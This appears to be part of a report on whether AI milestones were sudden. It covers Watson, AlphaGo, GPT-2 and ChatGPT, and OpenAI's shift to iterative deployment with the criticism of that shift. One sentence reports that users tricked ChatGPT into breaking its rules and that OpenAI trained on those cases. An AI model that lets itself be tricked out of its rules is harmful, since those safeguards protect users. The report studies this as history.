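The buzzer also distorts the comparison with the winners cloud. A human dot includes only the clues on which that player beat two opponents to the buzzer, whereas Watson's curve assumes that it could answer without competing for the buzzer. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and a later estimate by Tesauro and colleagues shows that it is large. They calculated that the ten best human players try to answer 85.5 per cent of clues and get 91.5 per cent of those answers right. Without competition for the buzzer, such a player would answer about 78 of every 100 clues correctly. Watson, at the level reported in the autumn of 2010, would answer about 60 correctly if it attempted 70. It improved further before the match, but its speed on the buzzer probably accounted for a good deal of its lead on television.

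Watson also gained an advantage by calculating where the Daily Doubles were likely to be and how much to stake on them. Tesauro and colleagues found that, in simulated games, its full set of strategies raised its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent with no change in its ability to answer clues. IBM and the producers had also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, or that needed spoken instructions from the host.

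Luck also played a part. Late in the second game, Jennings was looking for the last Daily Double, which he thought was his only hope of catching Watson. He had narrowed it down to two clues but chose the wrong one, and Watson found it on the next turn. In practice games against former champions the previous autumn, Watson had won 39 out of 55, losing about three in ten to players who were, on the whole, weaker than Jennings and Rutter. A televised defeat would not have been statistically surprising, and it would have changed the headlines without changing Watson's measured progress.

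### After the broadcast

IBM's claim that Watson began an era of language processing is hard to support. The forecaster Paul Saffo told the Associated Press in 2011 that within five to ten years people would hold conversations with machines instead of typing search queries. He was roughly right, but OpenAI's ChatGPT, which made such conversations common from late 2022, used one large neural network trained on text and was not based on DeepQA's collection of separate scoring programs. Watson showed that a machine could answer questions on almost any subject, and its team's habit of testing the whole system was sound engineering, but the field's later progress came mainly from a different method.

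The win had a clearer effect on IBM's business. The company set out to apply Watson to medicine. Ferrucci's team had already tried the *Jeopardy!* system on 188 diagnosis questions from a quiz for doctors. By 2014 IBM had opened a new Manhattan headquarters for its Watson division, and it later created Watson Health, its first unit devoted to a single industry.

Watson's results after the match were disappointing. Four years later, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* described the system as struggling in health care. Darrow (2017), in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*, found plenty of headlines but no clear evidence of profit. One cancer clinic reportedly spent $62 million on a system developed with IBM, but according to BigDATAwire (2021), the system never had the major impact that IBM's project had promised.

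Mark Kris, a cancer specialist who led a deployment of Watson at Memorial Sloan Kettering, said one difficulty was that the information in a medical article that leads doctors to change a patient's treatment may not be the main point of the study. A more basic difficulty was probably that the team had improved its quiz system by testing it on thousands of old clues, each with a short answer known to be correct, while the best treatment for a particular patient is seldom known in that way. According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the advice given by the product Watson for Oncology came entirely from specialists' instructions on how to treat particular kinds of patient, and the product drew no conclusions of its own from medical data. IBM's executives replied that it was in its infancy and improving quickly.

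In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics products to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm (Francisco Partners, 2022). The companies did not disclose the price, but *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022) put it at more than $1 billion. The match had influenced IBM's plans for about a decade, but there is little sign that it changed medicine.

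The sale is weaker evidence about the technology, because IBM kept its core Watson software. IBM had also used the Watson name for many other products. Its history of Watson now lists analyzing satellite images to measure water use in California as one of Watson's achievements, which has little to do with answering quiz questions.

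## AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go, 2016

Five years after Watson's win, Google's London subsidiary DeepMind challenged a champion at the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. There are about 10^170 possible positions, and no simple count shows who is ahead, so the kind of search that Deep Blue used for chess worked badly in Go. In the summer of 2015, the best Go programs still played like strong amateurs.

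That October, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a professional and three-time European champion. AlphaGo won all five formal games, though Fan won two of five informal ones with less time per move. The match was private, and DeepMind announced the result only in late January 2016, with a paper in the journal *Nature*. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap, meaning extra stones for the weaker player at the start. In the words of Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, AlphaGo "burst into public consciousness".

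However, Fan was only a 2-dan professional, and the top grade is 9 dan. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that some commentators stressed the gap between Fan and AlphaGo's next opponent, Lee Sedol of South Korea, a 9-dan player with 18 international titles. Lee told reporters that he was confident of winning "at least this time", according to the AFP story *Game over?* (2016).

AlphaGo and Lee played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March. AlphaGo won four, losing only the fourth game. Lee said afterwards, "I didn't expect to lose" (Tobe, 2016, *Google's Go-playing AI system beat Korean grand master 4 out of 5*).

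As in 1997, one surprising move in the second game came to represent the whole match. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Sormani (2023), in *Interfacing AlphaGo*, studied how the people around the board made sense of the move, which the media later treated as a sign of superhuman intelligence. Lee had stepped out for a cigarette before AlphaGo played it, but in some other studies he leaves afterwards, which makes his absence look like a reaction to the move.

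### A decade early?

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), published in *Nature*, called the defeat of a professional "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". Rémi Coulom, who wrote the rival program Crazy Stone, had said something similar in *Wired*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs were improving by about one dan a year and at this rate might beat the world champion in about a decade.

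But this was not a consensus. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the Lee match, Brundage (2016) wrote that he knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on computer Go. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved one form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Game-AI specialists at a gathering around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

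The best forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 simply extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs. He predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. Some of that accuracy was luck, because progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015.

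### Studies of the coverage

Media scholars have studied this match more closely than most AI events. Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, compares it with Deep Blue's 1997 rematch against Kasparov, which *Newsweek* had billed as the brain's last stand. In Bory's account, the 1997 story pitted humankind against an obscure, humanlike player built from special hardware. DeepMind and the media instead presented AlphaGo as transparent software that played unlike a human and that people could cooperate with. They spoke of beauty and trust, and Bory argues that such language can make people more willing to accept intelligent systems in everyday life.

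Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, finds this contrast too simple. AlphaGo also depended on a great deal of hardware, and DeepMind was not very transparent, since it didn't give players access to the program. Both companies justified their work on games by pointing to more serious uses, with IBM citing drug development and DNA identification and DeepMind citing drug discovery and protein folding. Minocher notes that much of the 2016 coverage still presented the match as man against machine, and cites a content analysis by Curran, Sun and Hong (2020) in support.

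Curran and colleagues examined Chinese and American news coverage of AlphaGo. They counted how often different frames appeared and read the articles closely for what they treated as human or machine. The Chinese press was more likely than the American to present AlphaGo as non-threatening, which they attribute to cultural differences and to how each country understands Go. This result makes it hard to speak of a single worldwide change in the story between 1997 and 2016. It doesn't settle how sudden the win looked to reporters, since an article can describe the win as a great leap or as the next step whether or not it presents AlphaGo as threatening.

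The sociologist Werner Binder treats the match as a "social drama", the anthropologist Victor Turner's term for a public conflict that begins with a breach of the normal order and ends in a settlement or a split. TU Dresden's workshop report *AlphaGo als soziales Drama* (2022) summarises a talk in which Binder examined the stories, performances and images surrounding AlphaGo. He wanted to show that people had to give the match its significance, which did not follow automatically from the program's abilities. According to Minocher, Binder's 2021 and 2022 articles deal with the boundary between human and machine intelligence, and the contrast between "enchanted" accounts of a superhuman general intelligence and "disenchanted" ones of a narrow machine.

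Binder also called the match the starting gun for a global race in AI that attracted billions in investment. A study of narratives can't establish this causal claim on its own. It can show that investors and officials had a compelling story available, but not that they would have spent less without it. At the talk, Lutz Hagen raised a related point about the limits of analysing AI as a narrative.

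### China's "fever"

The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from China. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's Chinese business who now invests in AI companies, wrote in 2018 that China "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight. He compared the excitement to the American reaction to Sputnik, the first satellite, though he thought the Chinese excitement was not quite as great. The researcher Gabriele de Seta, who quotes Lee, adds that more than 280 million people in China watched the games online. Hassabis puts the total audience at over 200 million, so at least one of these numbers must be very rough.

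AlphaGo did attract interest in China. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) describes how the media's "hype machine went into overdrive" and how pressure grew on the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who had said AlphaGo could not defeat him. AlphaGo beat him in a three-game match in Wuzhen in May 2017.

De Seta takes the Chinese authorities' response to that second match as confirmation that the first had mattered, and suggests the authorities worried about a Chinese player losing to an American AI. An American Go Association newsletter mentions an article on the national security blog *Lawfare* about "alleged" censorship of the Wuzhen match. If officials did restrict coverage, they evidently cared about the symbolism of a defeat, but that doesn't show the match changed their plans for AI.

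The Chinese government published a national AI plan in July 2017, two months after Ke's defeat. The timing fits Lee's account, but governments take time to prepare such plans, Chinese companies had been investing in AI for years, and Lee was recalling the national mood as someone with money in the industry. De Seta also credits the Seoul match with spurring the South Korean government to put 1 trillion won into AI research, a more specific effect than the mood Lee recalled.

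### Inherited and new methods

AlphaGo's search method came from earlier Go programs. Most of the strong ones used Monte Carlo tree search, which transformed computer Go from 2006. From the current position, the program tries a line of moves, then finishes the game quickly with more or less random moves, called a rollout. It records the winner and repeats this thousands of times, returning more often to moves that have led to wins. Late in 2014, programmers also began to use deep neural networks, which had already greatly improved image recognition.

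DeepMind combined this search with two networks. The policy network gave a probability to each possible move, so that the search could concentrate on a few promising ones. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using games from an online server, and then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on games the policy network had played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimates with rollouts to judge the positions its search reached.

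The value network and the way both networks guided the search were the main novelties. Silver and colleagues found that even without the inherited search, the networks played about as well as the best existing programs did with search.

Hassabis argued in 2016 that these techniques were general, unlike the chess knowledge in Deep Blue. Brundage was more cautious because AlphaGo's search still used some handmade features and researchers with long experience of Go had shaped the training. Getting the same result by simply applying DeepMind's existing program for Atari video games to Go would have shown more generality.

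### AlphaGo against the trend

In 2017 DeepMind rated several versions of AlphaGo on a single Elo scale. The AlphaGo figures come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. The approximate figure for Crazy Stone comes from a chart in *AlphaGo Zero*, by Silver and Hassabis (2017). "Fan" and "Lee" are the versions that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. GPUs are graphics processors that also suit neural networks, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

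| Program | Date of match or publication | Elo rating | Special chips used in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Before AlphaGo | About 1,900 | None |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

The first AlphaGo was rated more than 1,200 Elo points above Crazy Stone, a gap at which the weaker program would win about one game in a thousand. AlphaGo then gained 595 points in the five months before the Lee match and 1,119 in the ten months after it, or between 110 and 120 points a month in both periods. Two intervals can't prove that progress was smooth, and the dates are when the matches were played, not when the programs were finished. Still, the Lee match seems to have come in the middle of a period of fast, fairly steady improvement.

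Outsiders could not see that climb. When commentators compared Fan with Lee in January 2016, they were judging a version of the program that was already three months old. By March its successor was strong enough to win about 97 per cent of games against it. Brundage put Lee's rating at around 3,500, and a player rated about 240 points above an opponent should expect to win a five-game match 4–1.

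DeepMind's scale has only one point for Crazy Stone, so it can't show a trend for the years before AlphaGo, but handicap games can show a rough one. Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs to make a game even, and one amateur grade is worth about one stone. Amateurs rise through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, places a 9-dan professional such as Lee at about 9 dan on the amateur scale.

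In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games against Taiwanese trainees who each gave it 11 stones. That put it at around 6 kyu. In 2012 the program Zen beat a 9-dan professional who gave it five and then four stones, which put it at about amateur 5 dan. Programs had gained ten grades in 15 years, or two-thirds of a stone a year. Another estimate of the rate, for 1980 to 2015, is one stone a year.

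How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was in March 2016 depends on the starting point and the assumed rate of progress. Starting from Zen's win in 2012, a gain of one stone a year would have brought programs to Lee's level, 9 dan, in 2016. At two-thirds of a stone a year, AlphaGo was about two years early. But the leading programs were still at about 5 dan in 2015. Starting from there, AlphaGo was three years early at the faster rate and five years early at the slower one. AlphaGo was also somewhat stronger than Lee, and each extra stone would add a year at the faster rate or a year and a half at the slower one.

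These estimates are below the ten-year threshold for a substantial jump in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*. They are also crude. computer-go.info lists several weaknesses in its data, including that human ratings come from different systems and that programs ran on anything from a laptop to AlphaGo's cluster. Rating points also don't convert into stones at a fixed rate, so it is hard to tell how many years ahead the much stronger Master was ten months later.

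Progress looks more gradual in Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020), which found that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best player. Grace dates the end of that period to the 2017 match with Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, rather than to the 2016 match with Lee Sedol.

### More computers or better programs?

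Brundage attributes much of the jump in 2015 to computing power. The largest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program had used. The smallest ran on 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, which was closer to what its rivals used. It was rated around 2,200, only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. By these figures, extra hardware accounted for about three-quarters of the gap between Crazy Stone and the version that beat Fan, although DeepMind measured the ratings at slightly different speeds.

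DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on its program Darkforest. Darkforest still improved by two or three grades within months after its developers adopted neural networks. A new version of Zen, which reportedly also used neural networks, briefly reached amateur 7 dan on an online server in January 2016. The trend was already turning upwards before DeepMind announced its result. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, and that there might be no departure from the trend after allowing for the extra money, people and data.

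That allowance does not settle whether capability jumped, however. A sudden increase in spending can cause a real jump, and opponents face the stronger program whatever it cost. The effects of hardware and method are also hard to separate. According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006 because the programs could not make good use of them. Monte Carlo tree search let programs benefit from faster processors, and neural networks made GPUs useful. Nobody had tested Crazy Stone on a cluster the size of AlphaGo's.

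Later versions of AlphaGo further weaken the hardware explanation. Master and Zero each played on a single machine with four TPUs, a twelfth of the number used against Lee, and were more than 1,000 points stronger. Silver and colleagues trace part of the gain to network design. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The reduction in hardware applies only to play, since training still took a large number of games.

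AlphaGo Zero also learned without any human games. It started with random moves and played against itself, and after each round DeepMind's training procedure adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's forecast of the result and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the first term penalises bad forecasts. The network's own move probabilities are p, and the better ones found by searching ahead are π. The second term therefore trains the network to pick immediately the moves it would otherwise have found only by searching. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which in turn provides better moves to learn from.

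Each round improved the program by a small amount, and Silver and colleagues describe the learning as smooth. Yet after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version that beat Lee. Anyone who checked only once a week would have missed the gradual improvement visible in DeepMind's training curve and seen the program go from random moves to superhuman play.

### What Go players did

The way people play Go changed later than the match. Minocher read more than 800 posts from an online Go forum between 2016 and 2020, along with newsletters of the American Go Association and DeepMind's own publications. Minocher found that players could not use AlphaGo, so they discussed what it meant for their game and supported building an alternative, Leela Zero. Their response went beyond the awe or dismay that some studies of the media suggest.

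According to the essayist Henrik Karlsson, a study by Shin, Kim and Kim found that human play began to improve about 18 months after AlphaGo, when Leela Zero was released. Leela Zero was open source, so players could study positions with it at home. The timing doesn't prove that the program caused the improvement, but that explanation is plausible. If it is correct, the turning point in the use of Go programs came when players got a strong one of their own, and the match in Seoul was an earlier cause.

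### DeepMind's own account

In 2017 DeepMind mostly described AlphaGo's progress as gradual. Silver and Hassabis called AlphaGo Zero the "latest evolution" of the program and presented a rating chart as evidence that AlphaGo had become "progressively stronger". They also spoke of breakthroughs, but mainly ones that similar techniques might achieve in other fields.

By the tenth anniversary, DeepMind was describing the match as a turning point. In a March 2026 article, Hassabis wrote that the win "heralded the beginning" of the modern era in AI, and that move 37 had shown the techniques were ready for scientific problems. He traced AlphaGo's influence to AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures and earned him and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and then to DeepMind's systems for mathematics and its general model, Gemini. In a comment for the same article, Lee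 called AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future".

Fast Company Middle East (2026), in an article that quotes Hassabis at length, likewise called the match "a history-making moment" for the entire field. Hansen Hsu's *AI and Play, Part 2* (2020), written for the Computer History Museum, made the narrower and more defensible claim that AlphaGo was one of the most influential demonstrations that deep learning was superior to the older approach of programming a machine with symbols and rules.

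Hassabis has ten years' hindsight, but he also heads the company whose history he is telling. The links he draws between AlphaGo and later systems vary in strength. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, uses AlphaZero's search and trial-and-error learning, and Hassabis calls it AlphaGo's most direct descendant. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from known protein structures and did not use self-play, so AlphaGo influenced it more through DeepMind's confidence and choice of problems than through a shared algorithm. His account of the forecasts has also changed. In 2016 he said experts had thought beating any professional was a decade away, but in 2026 he said they had thought this about beating a world champion.

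Hassabis is more reserved about move 37. He calls it a glimpse of what AI might do, but writes that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go.

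## GPT-2, ChatGPT and OpenAI's move to a continuous view of progress

On 14 February 2019, nearly three years after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text a user gave it. GPT-2 became famous largely because OpenAI refused to publish the full version, not because it had beaten a champion as AlphaGo had.

GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as "a direct scale-up" of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and more than ten times the training text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages. It could write a page of coherent prose, but not every time.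 Its best-known sample, about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, reportedly took ten attempts, and other samples contained errors such as fires burning under water.

How big a step GPT-2 was depends on the measure. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it got 63 per cent of the words right, up from a previous record of 59 per cent. But the record for perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, fell by more than nine-tenths on the same test, from 99 to 8.6. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the record perplexity fell only from 18.3 to 17.5. OpenAI's table gives no dates for the earlier records, so it can't show how many years of progress any of these gains equals.

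OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 on the material used in these tests, but some of the systems it beat had been trained on it. GPT-2 could also summarise, translate and answer questions to some extent without special training for those tasks, though far less well than specialised systems.

### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a much smaller version instead. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong and promised to discuss the subject again in six months. It also acknowledged that other researchers could build a copy.

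The next day, the Independent published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), which reported that the results were far better than any earlier attempt at computer-written text. The headline paraphrased OpenAI's announcement, which does not contain the words "too dangerous". The paraphrase had some basis, since OpenAI was holding back the model for fear of misuse, but it made a worry about cheap spam and propaganda sound more ominous. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a similar headline "overwrought".

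The Next Web observed that coverage immediately focused on the decision to withhold the model, and that few outlets simply reported the research. Specialists were also more interested in the decision than in the program. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal to the laboratory to publish the model, described GPT-2 as a scaled-up version of its predecessor and one of a series of ever larger language models. It said that OpenAI's impressive results were unsurprising. The laboratory's approach to publication, rather than the model, broke with the past.

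### Four models in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI published a second, larger version of GPT-2 and called its policy "staged release". Two more versions followed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger models on a ten-point scale.

| Date of release | Parameters | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Not given |
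| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last two models each had about twice as many parameters as the one before. The first doubling raised the credibility score by 0.65 points and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI cited the small second gain as one reason for releasing the full model. It used a trend across its own models to decide whether the next release would be safe, which is close to what it later called iterative deployment.

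Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave two reasons for the nine-month delay. It let OpenAI study the risks of one model before releasing the next, and they hoped it would give the public time to become more suspicious of what it reads. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but its partners at the Middlebury Institute showed, in tests with four ideologies, that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

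The delay had less effect on who could build such a model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger models. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported mixed opinions. Vanya Cohen, who had helped make a public copy, argued that withholding the original mainly slowed research on detecting fake text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy but set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had adopted a staged release, approved of the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

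Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that AI researchers would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create them. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a later essay in which Clark compared forecasting AI's dangers to betting on a financial market, where one can be right about the direction but wrong about the timing. By then, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

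### A low-key research preview

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anybody could type a question and get an answer. According to an account that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI "reversed course" that month, after alternatives to ChatGPT had failed to catch on inside the company.

ChatGPT launched so quietly that many OpenAI employees did not notice. According to a report quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess in a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, 100 million monthly users in two months, and 900 million weekly users by February 2026.

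*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), Fortune's account of the launch, described ChatGPT as one of the rare products that bring a technology out of the laboratory and into ordinary life, and compared it to the Netscape web browser and the iPhone. Netscape did not make the first web browser, and people used smartphones before the iPhone. The comparison therefore fits a turning point in the technology's use better than a jump in what it could do, although a reader could easily take it as both.

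Companies reacted almost as quickly as users. By March 2023 OpenAI had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft and formed an alliance with the consulting firm Bain, and Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard.

### What ChatGPT's makers thought was new

Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. All four were surprised by its popularity. Jan Leike, who led the team working to make models do what their users want, said of the reasons, "we don't understand. We don't know." The scientist Liam Fedus recalled that OpenAI had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

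They had good technical reasons for this modesty. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020 and had since updated it to GPT-3.5. In January 2022 it released InstructGPT, a version adjusted to follow instructions. Programmers could build these models into their own software, but OpenAI did not market them to the public. ChatGPT started from the same language model as InstructGPT. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, said that the models' abilities on standard benchmarks "don't actually differ substantially". Leike said that the same basic models had been available to programmers for almost a year.

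The main adjustment was a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions, or with anything else that might plausibly follow. OpenAI therefore had people choose the better of two responses, many times over, and used their choices to train the model to give the kind of answer they preferred. It had already done this for InstructGPT. For ChatGPT it added examples of conversation and rewarded habits that suit an assistant, such as asking what an unclear question means. Fedus said that the conversational data had "a big positive impact".

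The interface mattered too. ChatGPT users did not have to write a program or learn to phrase a request so that the model would continue it usefully. If the first answer was wrong, they could say so and try again. Schulman thought ChatGPT was better at inferring what people wanted, and Leike called the improvement in usefulness "amazing progress".

By Schulman's account, ChatGPT was therefore not a discontinuity on standard benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly consist of separate questions with fixed answers, and ChatGPT's new strength was conversing with people who might not know exactly what to ask. ChatGPT's makers gave Heaven no score for that, so their account can't rule out a jump in conversational ability. They also had an interest in calling the model familiar, because that supported their decision to release it under the same safety standards as before. The betting pool is independent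 evidence that OpenAI's staff did not expect a sensation.

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the company's view differed from everybody else's because people who work on the models every day forget how surprising they can be to outsiders. Researchers could compare ChatGPT with InstructGPT, while someone who had never used a language model saw several years of progress all at once. DeepMind's staff had a similar advantage over the public in 2016, since they had watched AlphaGo improve between its matches.

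Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he expected an outside developer to build something like ChatGPT, and that OpenAI built it only after urging others to do so, without success. Some developers remember this differently, because OpenAI's rules had long prohibited many kinds of chatbot. Either way, the delay shows that a capability can be available for months before many people use it.

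There is a much stronger case for calling ChatGPT a turning point in the use of AI than there is for Watson or AlphaGo, because hundreds of millions of people adopted it and kept using it. It is harder to say what would have happened without it, because the models were already on sale to programmers and other companies were working on their own chatbots. A popular one might have appeared within a year or two anyway.

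### From continuity to iterative deployment

In March 2025, OpenAI drew a general argument from this experience in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, to arrive in a "discontinuous moment". It had thought that systems able to solve only toy problems would suddenly become able to change the world. It now expected the first AGI to be one in a series of gradually more useful systems.

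This change of view gave OpenAI a safety reason to release its systems. If AGI arrives suddenly, developers can learn little about it from earlier systems and can prepare only by rehearsing, treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI said it had done this with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the next system will resemble the present one, so a developer can learn from the present one's mistakes while they are still fairly small. Many of those mistakes appear only when large numbers of people use the system, so releasing it helps make the next one safer. It also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment.

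Altman had defended the same policy on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024. OpenAI had shown the public each GPT model in turn instead of working in secret until GPT-5, he said, because AI and surprise do not go well together and institutions need time to adjust. When Fridman said that progress still looked like a series of leaps from outside, Altman answered that perhaps OpenAI should release its models in even smaller steps. (Many users had the opposite complaint about GPT-5 in 2025, which they found too small a step.)

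ChatGPT gives this argument mixed support. OpenAI's staff predicted the model's faults fairly well from earlier models. Agarwal told Heaven that the only unwanted outputs they found in tests before launch were of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. After launch, they collected examples of users tricking ChatGPT into breaking its rules and used them in training, and they would have had fewer of these examples if they had kept the model in the laboratory.

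But the staff badly misjudged how many people would use ChatGPT. Agarwal said its popularity had made known problems critical, and Schulman admitted he had underestimated how much people would care about its politics. The harm a system does depends on how many people use it and for what, as well as on its abilities. A small step in capability led to a sudden change in use, the kind of surprise iterative deployment is supposed to prevent.

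Even with a continuous view of progress, OpenAI wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it might restrict a dangerous system to trusted users or release only something the system had made. It also described ChatGPT's launch as a Rorschach test, in which people reveal themselves by what they see in inkblots. It said that people who expected discontinuous progress thought the launch was bad for safety, while people who expected continuous progress thought it was a chance to learn.

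### Was GPT-2's release already gradual?

The quickest objection came from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped write its announcements about GPT-2. His 2016 analysis of AlphaGo had found a smaller departure from the trend than many reports implied. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, and TechCrunch, in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported the objection, which he made on social media. Brundage said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each stage, and that none of this had depended on a belief in discontinuous progress. He saw the staged release as an early example of the policy OpenAI now presented as a change of mind.

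The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In the February announcement, OpenAI described GPT-2 as a larger version of an existing model and gave fake news, impersonation and spam as its reasons for caution. It did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. The reports on later stages read very much like arguments for iterative deployment.

OpenAI was right that it initially withheld the model, but the evidence does not support its explanation of why. In February the company said only that it would not release the full model and would discuss the matter again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, which MIT Technology Review reported at the time as a revision of its position. Later that year, Solaiman and colleagues, including Brundage, wrote that OpenAI had "chose[n] a staged release process", which made the plan sound more settled than it had looked in February.

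Brundage was more worried about the lesson people would draw. If they treat OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as a mistake because nothing terrible happened, anyone who wants to delay a future model may have to prove that the danger is imminent. He thought this burden of proof would be dangerous for advanced systems. OpenAI partly addresses this concern in its statement, where it also says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, but it doesn't say how much evidence would be enough to stop a release.

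### Continuous does not mean slow

The word "continuous" is confusing. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, though the response's writer speaks only for themself. Forecasters usually call progress continuous when new results follow the past trend. Such progress is predictable but may still be extremely fast.

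Suppose some measure of AI's ability doubles every year. After ten years it has risen from 1 to 1,024, and half of that final level arrived in the last year. Nobody who had extrapolated the doubling would be surprised, and AI Impacts' method would find no discontinuity. The last year could still bring more change than a government or a safety team can handle.

The MIRI response points to a tension in OpenAI's statement. OpenAI described progress as steady enough for people to adapt to, but also expected AGI's transformative effects to begin within a few years and eventually to change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s. If "continuous" means on trend, trial and error won't necessarily be safe, and if it means slow, it contradicts OpenAI's forecast. The response calls this "doublespeak" and suggests that OpenAI needed to change its mind to justify decisions that its earlier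 views would have ruled out.

The two parts of the statement are compatible if the changes take many decades, since OpenAI only expected them to start within a few years. But OpenAI didn't say how fast progress would be, and its argument depends on this, because people can learn from each system before building the next only if the systems arrive slowly enough.

### Too early or too late

Zvi Mowshowitz was more sympathetic to OpenAI in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a post on his AI newsletter. He agreed that releasing models was helpful on balance, for the time being and with proper precautions. But he objected to waiting for visible harm, arguing that if people refuse to respond "too early" to something that grows exponentially, they will respond too late.

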